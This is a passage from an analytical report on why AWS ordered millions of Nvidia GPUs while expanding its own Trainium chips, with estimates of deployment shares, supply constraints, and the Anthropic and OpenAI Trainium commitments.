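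Jassy also has reasons to emphasize Trainium whatever he expects to happen. Doing so encourages investors to believe that Amazon's AI spending will be profitable. It also strengthens Amazon's position when it negotiates prices with Nvidia, because a buyer with a good alternative can refuse a bad offer.

### Too few chips of either kind

In July 2026 Amazon raised its planned capital spending for the year by $20 billion, to $220 billion, because memory and other components had become more expensive. Jassy said "we will still not have enough capacity to meet all the demand" (CRN, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). He expected the shortage to continue in 2027 and called the demand already in place for 2028 "striking". In October he said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, which works out at about 2.25 million a year. "Customers are gobbling it up," he told investors (D'Innocenzio,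 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

Nvidia describes a similar shortage. Kress said that customers' forecasts implied Nvidia's revenue would double, but that the company had only enough supply to grow by about 70 percent. She expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of fiscal 2028, in January 2028.

If AWS takes every chip it can get, its purchases depend mainly on what its suppliers can deliver. A large GPU order then shows that Nvidia can make a lot of GPUs, but not what AWS would buy if GPUs and Trainium chips were both plentiful. This conclusion follows from what Jassy and Huang have said about supply, though neither has drawn it and it would suit neither of them.

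The conclusion holds only if chips are scarcer than the space and power to run them. Suppose AWS has a finished building with power for 100 racks of equipment but can obtain only 40 racks of GPUs and 40 of Trainium. It will install all 80, and the equal split will reflect only what was available. If it can instead obtain 100 racks of each, every GPU rack it installs displaces a Trainium rack, so the split reveals a preference.

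In October 2025, power seemed to be a tighter limit than chips. Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?* remarked that Jassy did not see access to chips as the constraint, though its author had assumed it was. Amazon has since been adding power quickly and plans to double its 2025 capacity by the end of 2027.

Meanwhile, chips have become harder to get. When James Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked Huang in August to rank the shortages of power, memory and chip manufacturing, he said "our entire supply chain is challenged." Kress singled out memory, whose price had risen more than Nvidia expected. Trainium also uses high-bandwidth memory, so Amazon can't escape that shortage by using its own chip. AWS is most likely short of both chips and power, in proportions that vary by site. If so, the order is some evidence of a preference for Nvidia's chips, but weaker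 evidence than its size suggests.

By July 2026 customers had already reserved most of AWS's capacity for 2027 and some for 2028, according to VectorShift, and most of its AI capacity was under contract for at least five years. These commitments make the purchase of 2 million GPUs less risky than it would be if AWS still had to find customers for all of them. Customers' preferences also matter, because some of those who signed the contracts presumably asked for a particular chip, though the number who did is not public.

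The plan's length is also some evidence against the shortage explanation, because it runs to the end of 2028, eleven months beyond the period for which Kress has forecast a bottleneck. AWS may expect the shortage to last, as Jassy's comment about 2028 suggests. It may also expect customers to want Nvidia's chips when they can choose freely.

Talk of shortage is useful to both companies. Nvidia is raising prices in early 2027, which is easier to defend when customers are competing for chips. Amazon had negative free cash flow of $42.4 billion in the year to September 2026, meaning it spent that much more than its operations brought in. Its shares fell 7 percent in after-hours trading when it published the figure. Jassy needs investors to believe that AWS can sell whatever it builds, and so far its sales support that. AWS's revenue grew 39.3 percent in the third quarter, its fastest rate in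 nearly five years, according to D'Innocenzio. Customers had also contracted for $578 billion of future services, 鲍 reported, or about three years of revenue at the current rate.

### Amazon's explanation that customers want choice

Officially, Amazon offers both kinds of chip because customers want "the freedom to choose the best tools for their AI workloads," as Garman said in the company's August announcement. Jassy had made a broader argument a year earlier, when he told investors that no single supplier ever serves a whole market for long or meets every need.

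Either customers' desire for choice or a shortage of chips could lead AWS to buy large numbers of both GPUs and Trainium. If customers want choice, AWS will stock both even when it can get as many of each as it likes, and the mix will follow what customers pick. If shortage is the main reason, today's mix is a poor guide to what AWS would buy when chips are plentiful. It might cut its GPU orders sharply once it had enough Trainium, or stop expanding Trainium once GPUs were easy to get.

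A shortage also limits customers' choice of chips. Trainium3 was already nearly sold out in April 2026, so a company that preferred it but couldn't get enough might have rented GPUs instead, and AWS would have recorded that as demand for Nvidia. The reverse must happen too, when a company that wants GPUs settles for Trainium because it is available sooner.

In his December speech, Garman asked why so many customers run their Nvidia work on AWS and gave mostly reasons to choose AWS: its security, its network, and the convenience of keeping GPUs near the data and programs customers already have there. Customers who use Trainium on AWS get the same advantages. Some of what Huang calls demand for Nvidia's platform may therefore be demand for AWS from customers whose software happens to run on Nvidia's chips.

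AWS's talk of "choice" is also diplomatic, because it lets the company praise both Nvidia's GPUs, which it needs in good supply, and its own competing chip. Techstrong IT stayed close to this official line, describing AWS as balancing its investment in Nvidia hardware with the development of Trainium.

### How analysts and the press responded

Stock analysts paid more attention to Nvidia's forecast than to the AWS order. Kress announced the order near the start of the August call, and none of the eight analysts who then asked questions mentioned it. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein calculated that the forecast implied about $200 billion more revenue than Nvidia's previous outlook and asked which products would bring it in. Joe Moore of Morgan Stanley asked what was keeping Nvidia from growing as fast as demand. The order was probably less urgent to the analysts because the forecast was so large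 and the order came without a price.

Competition from custom chips did concern the analysts. CJ Muse of Cantor Fitzgerald spoke of "tremendous investor focus" on Nvidia's share of inference, and asked how that share would change as more companies used agents. Huang replied that agents make AI work more varied, which favors a system that can do everything. Arya's question about OpenAI and Anthropic was more pointed, because those companies are among the largest users of accelerators. If they move their work to their own chips or to Trainium, AWS will have to find other customers for its GPUs.

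These analysts work for firms that sell research or trading services to investors, and some of those firms have closer ties to Nvidia. Schneider's employer, Goldman Sachs, is one of six financial firms with which Nvidia plans to raise more than $500 billion for AI data centers.

According to ServerNews, Bloomberg read the order as a sign that Amazon still means to use Nvidia's products, although it has been developing competitive accelerators for several generations. That conclusion is sound but modest, because all three explanations accept that AWS can't do without Nvidia in 2027 and 2028. They disagree about why, and about how long that will last.

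### Five questions that separate the views

The three views lead to different expectations on five points:

1. How many chips of each kind is AWS installing, and what limits the number? If GPUs gain share while Trainium is readily available, customers probably do want Nvidia's platform. A rising Trainium share would support Jassy only if AWS could have had more GPUs and the power to run them. If both chips sell out as fast as they arrive, the shares mostly reflect supply.
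2. How many companies want Trainium? A few very large AI developers could account for most of the commitments. The comparison with Graviton works only if thousands of ordinary companies end up using the chip too, whether directly or through Bedrock.
3. Is Trainium cheaper for the same work? Jassy's argument depends on it. Nvidia's answer is that a more expensive chip can cost less to use if it produces enough, but the sellers' figures are far apart. Kress said that Rubin cuts the cost of each token by a factor of 35 compared with Blackwell Ultra, whereas Garman's figure for inference performance was two and a half times.
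4. How hard is it to move software from Nvidia's chips to Trainium? If it takes a few days, customers will follow the price, and Nvidia's margin will be at risk. If it takes months of expert work, many will stay with Nvidia even when Trainium is cheaper.
5. How much does Trainium itself depend on Nvidia? The more Amazon uses Nvidia's chip-to-chip connections and memory technology in it, the more Nvidia could earn from Trainium's success, and the less it would lose if AI work moved from its GPUs to Amazon's chips.

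## How many chips of each kind AWS is installing

AWS is probably adding more Trainium chips than Nvidia GPUs, but the GPUs supply most of the new computing power. A current Nvidia GPU can do two to six times as much arithmetic per second as a Trainium3 chip, depending on the numerical precision. Amazon does not regularly publish how many chips it installs from each maker, so estimates of the split rely on a few figures from its earnings reports.

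### The figures Amazon has disclosed

Amazon (2026) reported in February that it had "landed" 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, apparently meaning it had taken delivery of them. More than 500,000 of these, over a third, were in Project Rainier, the cluster on which Anthropic trains its Claude models. The cluster had grown since AWS was building it, when *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) put it at 400,000 chips.

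According to the April report, Amazon had brought in more than 2.1 million AI chips in twelve months, over half of them Trainium. MarketBeat quoted Jassy as telling investors that "the largest number of AI chips we're bringing in are Trainium". He added that AWS was still ordering "substantial quantities" from Nvidia.

The February figure narrows the range that "more than half" could cover. The 1.4 million Trainium2 chips were the total since the chip's launch in December 2024, and some arrived before the twelve months began. Unless deliveries surged in February and March, Amazon can't have received many more than 1.4 million Trainium chips during the period. That puts Trainium's share between a half and about two-thirds, or 1.05 million to 1.4 million chips. The other 700,000 to 1.05 million were presumably almost all Nvidia GPUs.

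Jassy's October figure was one accelerator installed about every 14 seconds. Neither Millward nor D'Innocenzio reports a breakdown by chipmaker.

### From 14 seconds to a yearly split

The October rate of one chip every 14 seconds comes to about 2.25 million a year. AWS's two Nvidia plans add up to more than 3 million GPUs from 2026 through 2028, an average of about 1 million a year. If the October rate held for all three years, Nvidia would supply 44 percent of the chips and Trainium nearly all the rest. That is consistent with what Amazon reported in April.

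An average of 1 million GPUs a year is also close to what AWS was receiving before it announced either plan, so the number of Nvidia chips it takes each year may not have changed much, despite headlines about doubling and tripling. Each new chip is much more powerful, though. The true yearly number could also be higher, because the March plan may not include GPUs that AWS had already ordered by then.

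The overall rate has hardly changed either. The 2.1 million chips in the year to March work out to one every 15 seconds, compared with one every 14 seconds in October, though the two rates are only roughly comparable because landing a chip is not quite the same as installing it. Over roughly the same months, Amazon's quarterly capital spending rose 76 percent, from $43.2 billion in the first quarter to the $75.9 billion that 鲍 reported for the third. Much of the extra money must have gone into more expensive chips and memory, and into buildings that will open later.

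The number of chips AWS installs each year will probably rise through 2028. Amazon (2026) projects that AWS's revenue will grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, and Jassy expects capital spending to be "meaningfully more" in 2027 than in 2026. If annual chip installations also grew by 40 percent a year, AWS would install about 9.8 million chips over the three years, and 3 million Nvidia GPUs would be 31 percent of them.

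The number of chips AWS adds each year may grow more slowly than its revenue. AWS earns revenue from all its installed chips, a total that keeps growing even if it adds the same number every year, and newer chips do more work and rent for more. AWS could also buy more GPUs than it has announced. The 44 percent figure illustrates the scale of the Nvidia plans and is not a forecast.

### What counts as one GPU

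A Blackwell Ultra or Rubin GPU is a package that holds two large dies (pieces of silicon) working together as one processor. If AWS were counting each die as a GPU, 2 million GPUs would be only 1 million packages, with half the computing power of 2 million packages.

Nvidia has counted GPUs both by die and by package. In March 2025 it called its planned Rubin rack the NVL144, after the number of dies, but later renamed it NVL72, after the number of packages. SemiAnalysis explains that the 72 in the older Blackwell rack's name is the number of GPUs that Nvidia's NVLink connection joins. The 2 million are therefore very probably packages. Rubin Ultra is the least certain case, because Nvidia's 2025 roadmap put four dies in each package.

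### The split by compute, memory and power

The 14-second rate works out to 1 million GPUs and 1.25 million Trainium chips a year. The table uses those numbers and assumes that all the GPUs are Blackwell Ultra and all the Trainium chips are Trainium3. Nvidia's compute ratings are for ordinary ("dense") arithmetic. Nvidia also advertises higher speeds for models in which the chip can skip some of the zeros, but few customers can use them.

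| Measure | One Blackwell Ultra GPU | One Trainium3 chip | Nvidia's share of the year's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1 | 1 | 44% |
| Peak compute, 16-bit | about 2,500 TFLOPS | 671 TFLOPS | 75% |
| Peak compute, 8-bit | about 5,000 TFLOPS | 2,517 TFLOPS | 61% |
| Peak compute, 4-bit | about 15,000 TFLOPS | 2,517 TFLOPS | 83% |
| HBM capacity | 288 GB | 155 GB (144 GiB) | 60% |
| HBM bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s | 57% |
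| Power, with a share of the server | about 2 kW | 1 to 1.5 kW (assumed) | 52–62% |

The power row is the roughest estimate. A rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs draws around 140 kilowatts, or about 2 kilowatts per GPU, including the rack's CPUs and networking. Amazon discloses much less about Trainium3's power use, so we assumed a range for it. Nvidia's share of the power would fall below half only if each Trainium3 chip, including its part of the server, drew more than 1.6 kilowatts.

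Chip counts give the strongest support to Jassy's case that AI work is moving to Trainium. By any measure of compute, Nvidia supplies most of what AWS is adding, which fits Huang's account better. Nvidia's lead is largest at 4 bits, where Trainium3 gains no speed from the lower precision, and at 16 bits, which developers often use for training. Its lead is smallest in memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a chip can generate an answer. Based on these specifications, Trainium's share of AWS's new capacity is larger for inference than for training.

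Power may be the fairest measure of AWS's priorities, because a data center has a fixed supply of electricity and its owner has to decide which machines get it. By that measure, AWS is dividing its new AI capacity roughly evenly between Nvidia's chips and Trainium, with Nvidia probably somewhat ahead.

All the compute shares depend on AWS counting each package as one GPU. If it were counting dies, Nvidia's share of 8-bit compute would drop from 61 to 44 percent, the same as its share of the chips.

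The mix will also change as new generations arrive. If AWS installed 1 million Rubin GPUs and 1.25 million Trainium4 chips in a year, Trainium would supply about 48 percent of the 4-bit compute, compared with 17 percent in the table. This estimate assumes that Rubin has about 2.3 times the compute of Blackwell Ultra and that Trainium4 has ten times the 4-bit compute of Trainium3, the figure Garman gave in December 2026. With the sixfold gain that Amazon was still projecting in February 2026, Trainium's share would be about 35 percent. AWS probably won't install that many Trainium4 chips, since each will draw much more power than a Trainium3, and Rubin Ultra will increase Nvidia's compute again. Still, the gap is so large in 2026 partly because one Trainium generation is weak at 4 bits.

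### What the money shows

Amazon plans to raise its capital spending from $128 billion in 2025 to $220 billion in 2026. These totals cover the whole company, including warehouse robots and satellites, but AWS accounts for most of the 2026 figure. At the assumed price of $30,000 to $50,000 each, 1 million GPUs a year would cost $30 billion to $50 billion, or 14 to 23 percent of the 2026 budget.

That is close to the $50 billion a year that Jassy thinks Amazon's chip business would take in if it sold its chips outright. His figure includes Graviton and Nitro as well as Trainium, so at market prices AWS is probably adding more Nvidia hardware than Trainium. Amazon pays much less than the market price for its own chips, which makes Nvidia's share of its actual chip spending even larger.

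Amazon's spending has been uneven. It spent $53.1 billion in the second quarter, according to StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the July earnings call, and about $172 billion over the first three quarters. To finish the year at $220 billion, it would have to spend about $48 billion in the fourth quarter, 37 percent less than in the third. Either Amazon paid for a lot of equipment early or it will spend more than $220 billion. Quarterly spending is therefore a poor guide to how many chips AWS installs in the same quarter.

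On the July call, Jassy said AWS starts spending on a data center about two years before it can install servers, but typically buys the servers only a few months before customers use them. "If the demand isn't there, we won't spend the capital," he said. In the August plan, AWS gives a number of GPUs up to 28 months ahead. It would have little reason to do that if it thought it could buy GPUs freely at a few months' notice, so the plan is probably also meant to secure a place in Nvidia's queue.

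This is evidence that Nvidia's GPUs are scarce, not that Trainium chips are. If GPUs are scarce because customers want them, AWS has to commit early, and Huang's explanation holds. His explanation is doubtful only if AWS is buying GPUs in place of Trainium chips it couldn't get.

### Was there too little Trainium?

Trainium has been in short supply throughout 2026. In February Amazon called Trainium2 "fully subscribed" and expected to commit nearly all of its Trainium3 supply by midyear. In April Jassy said customers had already reserved much of Trainium4, which was then about 18 months from broad availability. In July he described "an incredible amount of demand for Trainium."

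AWS therefore could not have offered Trainium to everyone who might have wanted it. But the fact that Trainium sold out doesn't establish how many customers took GPUs instead, or why there were too few Trainium chips. Amazon has to decide well in advance how many to order. It may have ordered cautiously before it knew that Anthropic and OpenAI would commit to gigawatts of Trainium capacity. It may also have wanted more than its suppliers could make.

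The most important supplier is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures both Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. Its output is limited separately by how many silicon wafers it can process and by its capacity for advanced packaging, the step that mounts a processor and its HBM side by side on a shared base. Trainium3, Rubin and Blackwell Ultra all need advanced packaging. Trainium3 and Rubin also compete for wafers, because both use TSMC's 3-nanometer process. Blackwell Ultra uses an older process, so a shortage of 3-nanometer wafers would hold back Trainium3 but not Blackwell Ultra.

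Nvidia is the largest buyer of that packaging and reserves capacity far ahead. If Amazon couldn't get enough of it for Trainium, it could buy GPUs made with the capacity Nvidia had reserved. AWS would then be ordering GPUs because of Nvidia's position at TSMC, even if many AWS customers would have been content with Trainium. Nvidia would still have an advantage, but it would shrink as TSMC added packaging capacity.

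Both chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is scarce. The HBM in 2 million Blackwell Ultra GPUs would be enough for about 3.7 million Trainium3 chips, so buying GPUs doesn't save memory. For the same amount of 8-bit compute, though, the two need nearly the same amount of memory, with about 17 TFLOPS per gigabyte for Blackwell Ultra and 16 for Trainium3. Rubin has as much memory as Blackwell Ultra and about twice the compute. AWS can therefore get more compute from each gigabyte with Rubin than with Trainium3, regardless of which chip its customers prefer.

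### Power as the competing limit

A shortage of electricity would point the other way, because GPUs and Trainium chips would then compete for the same power.

AWS added about 3.8 gigawatts of power in the twelve months before its October 2025 earnings call, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Amazon later reported adding 3.9 gigawatts in all of 2025. Jassy said in October that AWS had doubled its power since 2022 and would double it again by 2027. If AWS doubled its power by adding at least 3.8 gigawatts, it had at least 3.8 gigawatts in 2022 and at least 7.6 by late 2025. Doubling again would mean adding at least another 7.6 gigawatts in 2026 and 2027.

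If AWS spreads its deployments evenly, it will install about 2 million Nvidia GPUs in those two years. At 2 kilowatts each, they would need 4 gigawatts before cooling, and Rubin GPUs draw more than 2 kilowatts. The GPUs would therefore use at least half of the minimum planned increase in power capacity, and the rest has to supply Trainium, Graviton and everything else AWS runs. OpenAI has committed to about 2 gigawatts of Trainium and Anthropic to as much as 5, although much of that will come after 2027. AWS can run many of both chips, but probably not as many as its customers have asked for, so some GPUs will use power that could have gone to Trainium.

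Chips may nonetheless have been the tighter limit in 2026. In October 2025 Jassy called power the bottleneck but said the bottleneck might shift to chips, according to VectorShift. SemiAnalysis estimates that Amazon has secured more power than any cloud company except Google. As AWS gets more power, its mix of chips depends more on what its suppliers can deliver.

### SemiAnalysis's remark about Trainium supply

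The most direct claim that AWS buys GPUs because it is short of Trainium chips dates from early 2026, soon after Amazon announced its original $200 billion spending plan. Rallies' *Nvidia Shares Jump 7.9% on AWS’s $200 Billion AI Capex*, a short market summary on an investing site, says, citing SemiAnalysis, that a meaningful portion of the money would go to Nvidia's GPUs because of this shortage.

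A second summary, Rallies' *Amazon AWS Unveils $200 Billion AI CapEx with On-Time Gigawatt Data Centers*, identifies the speaker as Doug O'Laughlin, SemiAnalysis's president. But it describes the money as going to "Nvidia's Trainium", when Trainium is Amazon's own chip. Both summaries also treat the whole $200 billion as AWS spending on AI, although Amazon had announced it for the entire company. The first summary attributes a 7.9 percent rise in Nvidia's shares to the remark, but the spending plan alone could easily have caused the rise, since Amazon is one of Nvidia's largest customers.

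The two summaries agree on the main point, that a supply limit on Trainium would send money to Nvidia, but O'Laughlin's exact words and any qualifications remain uncertain. The claim is plausible because SemiAnalysis tracks chip production closely and Amazon was describing Trainium as sold out at the time. It was a forecast made before AWS announced either of its Nvidia plans, and AWS later bought a great many GPUs. But those purchases would also be expected under Huang's explanation, so they don't show which explanation is right.

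AWS and Nvidia both attribute the August plan to customer demand, and some of that demand was clearly for Nvidia's chips specifically. OpenAI's November 2025 contract was for Nvidia GPUs, and the government AI factories are to use them too. But OpenAI later committed to Trainium as well, starting in 2027. A customer that asks for Nvidia GPUs can still be willing to use other chips, especially if those were sold out when it signed.

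The shortage explanation is most convincing for 2026 and early 2027, when AWS has to rely on Trainium3, which is nearly sold out. It is weaker for 2028, because Trainium4 should be in production by then and Amazon intends to start selling Trainium outside AWS at the end of 2027. Chen (2026), in *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call*, links the decision to sell outside AWS to capacity at TSMC. Amazon would have little reason to sell Trainium chips to other data centers if it still had too few for its own cloud, unless its own data centers had run out of power for them. In either case, a lack of Trainium chips would no longer explain why AWS was still installing about a million Nvidia GPUs a year.

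## Who has committed to Trainium, and Amazon's plan to sell it outside AWS

Anthropic and OpenAI probably account for most of the $225 billion that customers had committed to Trainium by April 2026. Amazon has invested in both, and both also use large numbers of other chips. Many more businesses use Trainium through Bedrock, but few of them chose the chip themselves. Amazon intends to start selling Trainium to other companies for their own data centers in late 2027, which will test whether they want it without AWS.

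### The main contracts

OpenAI signed first, in February 2026. It agreed to add about $100 billion over eight years to the $38 billion it had already promised AWS for Nvidia GPUs. The deal includes about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, which OpenAI will start using in 2027, according to Amazon (2026).

Anthropic followed in April and promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. Amazon said the money would pay for tens of millions of Graviton cores as well as Trainium. The contract covers Trainium2 through Trainium4, with an option to buy later generations. Anthropic expected a large amount of Trainium2 capacity within months and Trainium3 at scale later in 2026, so its spending starts well before OpenAI's.

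Anthropic disclosed firmer terms when it filed to go public. It must spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). If it spends less, it must pay Amazon the difference. It can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach.

| Customer | Announced | Trainium capacity | Spending on AWS | Period |
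|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2026 | about 2 gigawatts | about $100 billion, plus an earlier $38 billion for Nvidia GPUs | eight years, with Trainium use starting in 2027 |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | up to 5 gigawatts | at least $110 billion, including Graviton | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Uber | by April 2026 | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| Pinterest | by July 2026 | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed |

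Uber uses Trainium3 to train AI models for its ride business. In its July results, Amazon (2026) also listed commitments from Pinterest and a group of smaller companies, including the AI startups TwelveLabs, Poolside and Decart. Amazon has since struck a $7.5 billion deal for most of Decart's technology and staff, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026).

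Meta, one of the largest AI developers, also signed a big chip deal with AWS in the same period, but it was for Graviton, Amazon's CPU, not Trainium. Meta agreed to use tens of millions of Graviton cores for the parts of an AI agent's work that don't run on an accelerator. The deal is good for Amazon's chip business, but it isn't evidence that Meta would use Trainium in place of Nvidia's GPUs.

### What a gigawatt of chips means

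The two large contracts state capacity in gigawatts because electricity limits how many machines a data center can run. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A customer with two gigawatts of Trainium can use as many chips as two gigawatts can run.

If a Trainium3 chip and its share of the server draw 1 to 1.5 kilowatts, as assumed earlier, a gigawatt will run about 670,000 to 1 million chips. Trainium4 will probably draw two and a half to five times as much power, so a gigawatt would run only about 130,000 to 400,000, though each would be much faster. Anthropic's five gigawatts could therefore run as many as 5 million chips or fewer than 1 million, depending on which chip it uses.

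The number of Nvidia GPUs that a gigawatt can power varies too. Anthropic rents a site in Memphis from Elon Musk's xAI that has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts of power, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. That is about 730,000 GPUs per gigawatt. With Blackwell Ultra GPUs, which use about 2 kilowatts each, it would be about 500,000. The number also depends on whether a contract counts only the power that reaches the servers or also the power used for cooling and other equipment.

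Anthropic's commitment is for "up to" five gigawatts, and its minimum payment of $110 billion probably won't cover all of that. At Huang's estimate of $60 billion per gigawatt, building five gigawatts with Nvidia's equipment would cost $300 billion. Trainium systems cost Amazon less, but the $110 billion would also have to pay for ten years of electricity and at least one replacement of the chips, which Amazon expects to last five or six years. Either Anthropic will spend far more than its minimum or it will use much less than five gigawatts for most of the decade.

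### What the $225 billion includes

Jassy gave the $225 billion total for Trainium on Amazon's April earnings call, just after mentioning the Anthropic and OpenAI deals, so it almost certainly includes both. On the same call, he said AWS's backlog, the future revenue customers have contracted for, was $364 billion. According to MarketBeat's transcript, that figure was for the end of March and excluded the new Anthropic contract. With Anthropic added, the backlog would have been at least $464 billion, and Trainium would have made up nearly half.

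Amazon has not published a newer dollar figure for Trainium, but Jassy reported in October that Trainium and Graviton commitments had risen more than twentyfold in a year. The AI-assisted Chinese transcript that 鲍 published suggests that commitments for each chip had grown that much, while the article above it can be read as giving a combined figure.

The OpenAI and Anthropic contracts could account for nearly all of that growth. If Trainium commitments were still $225 billion in October 2026, a twentyfold increase means they were about $11 billion a year earlier, and both contracts were signed in between.

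### Commitments and revenue

AWS earns revenue from a commitment only when it delivers the computing power. Anthropic's minimum would bring in about $11 billion a year if spread evenly, but AWS can't collect all of it unless it builds the data centers and installs the chips on time.

Amazon reports current revenue from its chips as an annual run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year:

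- In February 2026 Amazon put Trainium and Graviton together at more than $10 billion.
- In April it put the whole chip business at more than $20 billion, this time including Nitro.
- In July the chip business passed $25 billion.

Part of the jump from $10 billion to $20 billion in under three months comes from a change of definition. Jassy said the chip business had grown by nearly 40 percent from the previous quarter, which implies that it was already at about $14 billion in that quarter with Nitro included.

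None of these figures is for Trainium alone. AWS's AI business also passed a run rate of $25 billion in July, but that includes revenue from renting out Nvidia GPUs. The chip business includes CPUs and networking cards that often have nothing to do with AI. Trainium is part of both businesses, so its own revenue is probably well below $25 billion a year. Even at $25 billion a year, the commitments would take nine years to turn into revenue.

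Jassy's $50 billion is a hypothetical figure that assumes the year's chips are sold outright, to AWS as well as to others. If AWS rented out a chip for $9,000 a year, it would record $9,000 in the first year, while a company that sold the same chip for $22,500 would record the full price at once. When production is growing, selling outright makes current revenue look much larger, though renting can bring in more over the chip's life.

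The $50 billion estimate is plausible. SemiAnalysis values a Trainium3 chip at $20,000 to $25,000, according to TechSpot, so the 1.25 million Trainium chips a year estimated earlier would be worth $25 billion to $31 billion. That leaves roughly $20 billion for Graviton and Nitro. But most of those sales would be from Amazon to itself. TechSpot suggests that revenue could reach $100 billion by the time outside sales begin, but that figure has the same weakness because it starts from the $50 billion. It also assumes that the business keeps doubling every year.

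### How much rests on two companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have each committed more than $100 billion to AWS. If all of that were for Trainium, the two would account for about nine-tenths of the $225 billion. Their true share is lower, since both contracts also cover other services, but none of the other companies Amazon has named seems likely to make up much of the total, because they use far less AI computing. Jassy wrote in his April letter that AWS had completed other large agreements it had not announced, so there may be a big Trainium customer whose name isn't public.

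When an analyst asked in April how far the backlog extended beyond the big AI labs, Jassy said it was "not just one customer or two customers." He was talking about all of AWS, which has thousands of customers for storage, databases and ordinary computing, and he didn't make the same claim about Trainium.

Some demand comes from outside the long contracts. In October Jassy said that short-term capacity on older Trainium chips was selling for more than it had in the first half of the year. Computing power normally gets cheaper as chips age, so there is clearly demand for it. But GPUs were also scarce, and some of these buyers may have chosen Trainium only because it was available.

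#### Amazon's stakes in its customers

Amazon owns part of Anthropic and has agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Fortune (2026) valued the Anthropic stake at about $74 billion, based on a filing from April. Amazon has since put in another $5 billion and may add up to $20 billion more. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an agreement published with Anthropic's share filing caps Amazon's stake at 12 percent.

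Amazon's money could therefore come back to it as payments for Trainium, much as some of Nvidia's investments pay for GPUs. This is a limited concern for Anthropic, because Amazon's new investment of up to $25 billion is less than a quarter of Anthropic's $110 billion minimum. Anthropic also had $17.0 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone and held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. OpenAI's new commitment to AWS is weaker evidence of independent demand, because Amazon's full investment would equal about half of it.

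Anthropic trains its Claude models on Trainium, and a lab that depends on the quality of its models would be unlikely to accept a poor chip to get an investment it could find elsewhere. But the investments and the Trainium commitments came as a package, so the size of the commitments doesn't reliably show how much Trainium the labs would have chosen on price and performance alone.

If Anthropic gets into trouble, Amazon could also lose money on its stake while having to find new users for a large number of Trainium chips. By November, Anthropic had committed about $895 billion to computing and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within a year, which is slightly more than Anthropic's current annual revenue. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers, meanwhile, can leave at any time.

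#### The other chips they buy

Neither lab has committed to Trainium alone. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon are about 12 percent of its total spending commitments for computing and infrastructure. It owes Google more, at least $121.3 billion by July 2033, and expects to buy up to $150 billion of additional capacity on Google's AI chip, the TPU. It has also promised Microsoft at least $44.9 billion.

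Anthropic also uses Nvidia's GPUs. It pays $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for the Memphis site under a contract that runs to May 2029, which is more than its average minimum payment to Amazon. Anthropic still calls AWS its "primary training and cloud provider", but judging by its contracts, it will use almost any good accelerator it can get.

OpenAI's earlier contract for Nvidia GPUs at AWS remains in place. Both labs are also designing chips that could eventually replace some of what they buy from Amazon and Nvidia.

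The labs buy chips from more than one supplier, which supports parts of all three explanations for AWS's GPU order. Trainium is good enough for some of the most demanding users of AI chips, as Jassy argues, but they haven't abandoned Nvidia. They also need so much computing power that buying from one supplier doesn't have to mean buying less from another. The labs can afford engineers to adapt their software to several kinds of chip, so their choices are a poor guide to what smaller companies will do.

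### Bedrock customers who never chose Trainium

Bedrock is Amazon's best answer to the criticism that Trainium depends on two customers, because Amazon chooses the service's chips and mostly uses Trainium. By April 2026, more than 125,000 customers were using Bedrock, including almost 80 percent of the 100 largest US companies. By July, Amazon said Bedrock had hundreds of thousands of customers.

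Demand for the work that Trainium does is growing. Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock in the third quarter as they had a year earlier. Millward reports that inference now brings in "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue. Regardless of what its customers think of Nvidia, AWS will need fewer GPUs for that work if it can move more of it to Trainium.

But Bedrock doesn't remove the dependence on Anthropic, because a large share of its many customers are paying for Anthropic's models. In April Amazon said more than 100,000 customers were running Claude on AWS, which would be about four-fifths of Bedrock's customers if they all used it through Bedrock. Amazon added OpenAI's models to Bedrock that month and has added many others since, which should spread the risk.

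A Bedrock customer's use of Trainium doesn't show that it would rent the chip directly. AWS makes the software run on Trainium for Bedrock customers, but a company that builds its own models has to do that work itself. TechSpot reports that Reactor, an AI infrastructure startup, got a model running on Trainium in a couple of months with Amazon's help but still does most of its work on Nvidia hardware. So the comparison with Graviton, which thousands of companies chose for themselves, is still unproven.

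### From a possibility to a plan

Until now, Trainium has been available only through AWS. In his April 2026 letter, Jassy wrote that it was "quite possible" Amazon would sell racks of its chips to other companies. On the earnings call later that month, an analyst asked how Amazon could do so when it was already short of capacity. Jassy replied that Amazon would have to divide its supply between existing customers and rack sales, but saw "a good chance" of selling racks within a couple of years.

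By the end of July, Jassy saw a "real chance" of selling Trainium to data centers that Amazon doesn't operate (Chen, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*, 2026). In October, he said that customers kept asking Amazon to offer Trainium outside AWS and added, "We intend to do so late in 2027" (EconoTimes, *Amazon Plans to Make Trainium Available Beyond AWS in Late 2027*, 2026).

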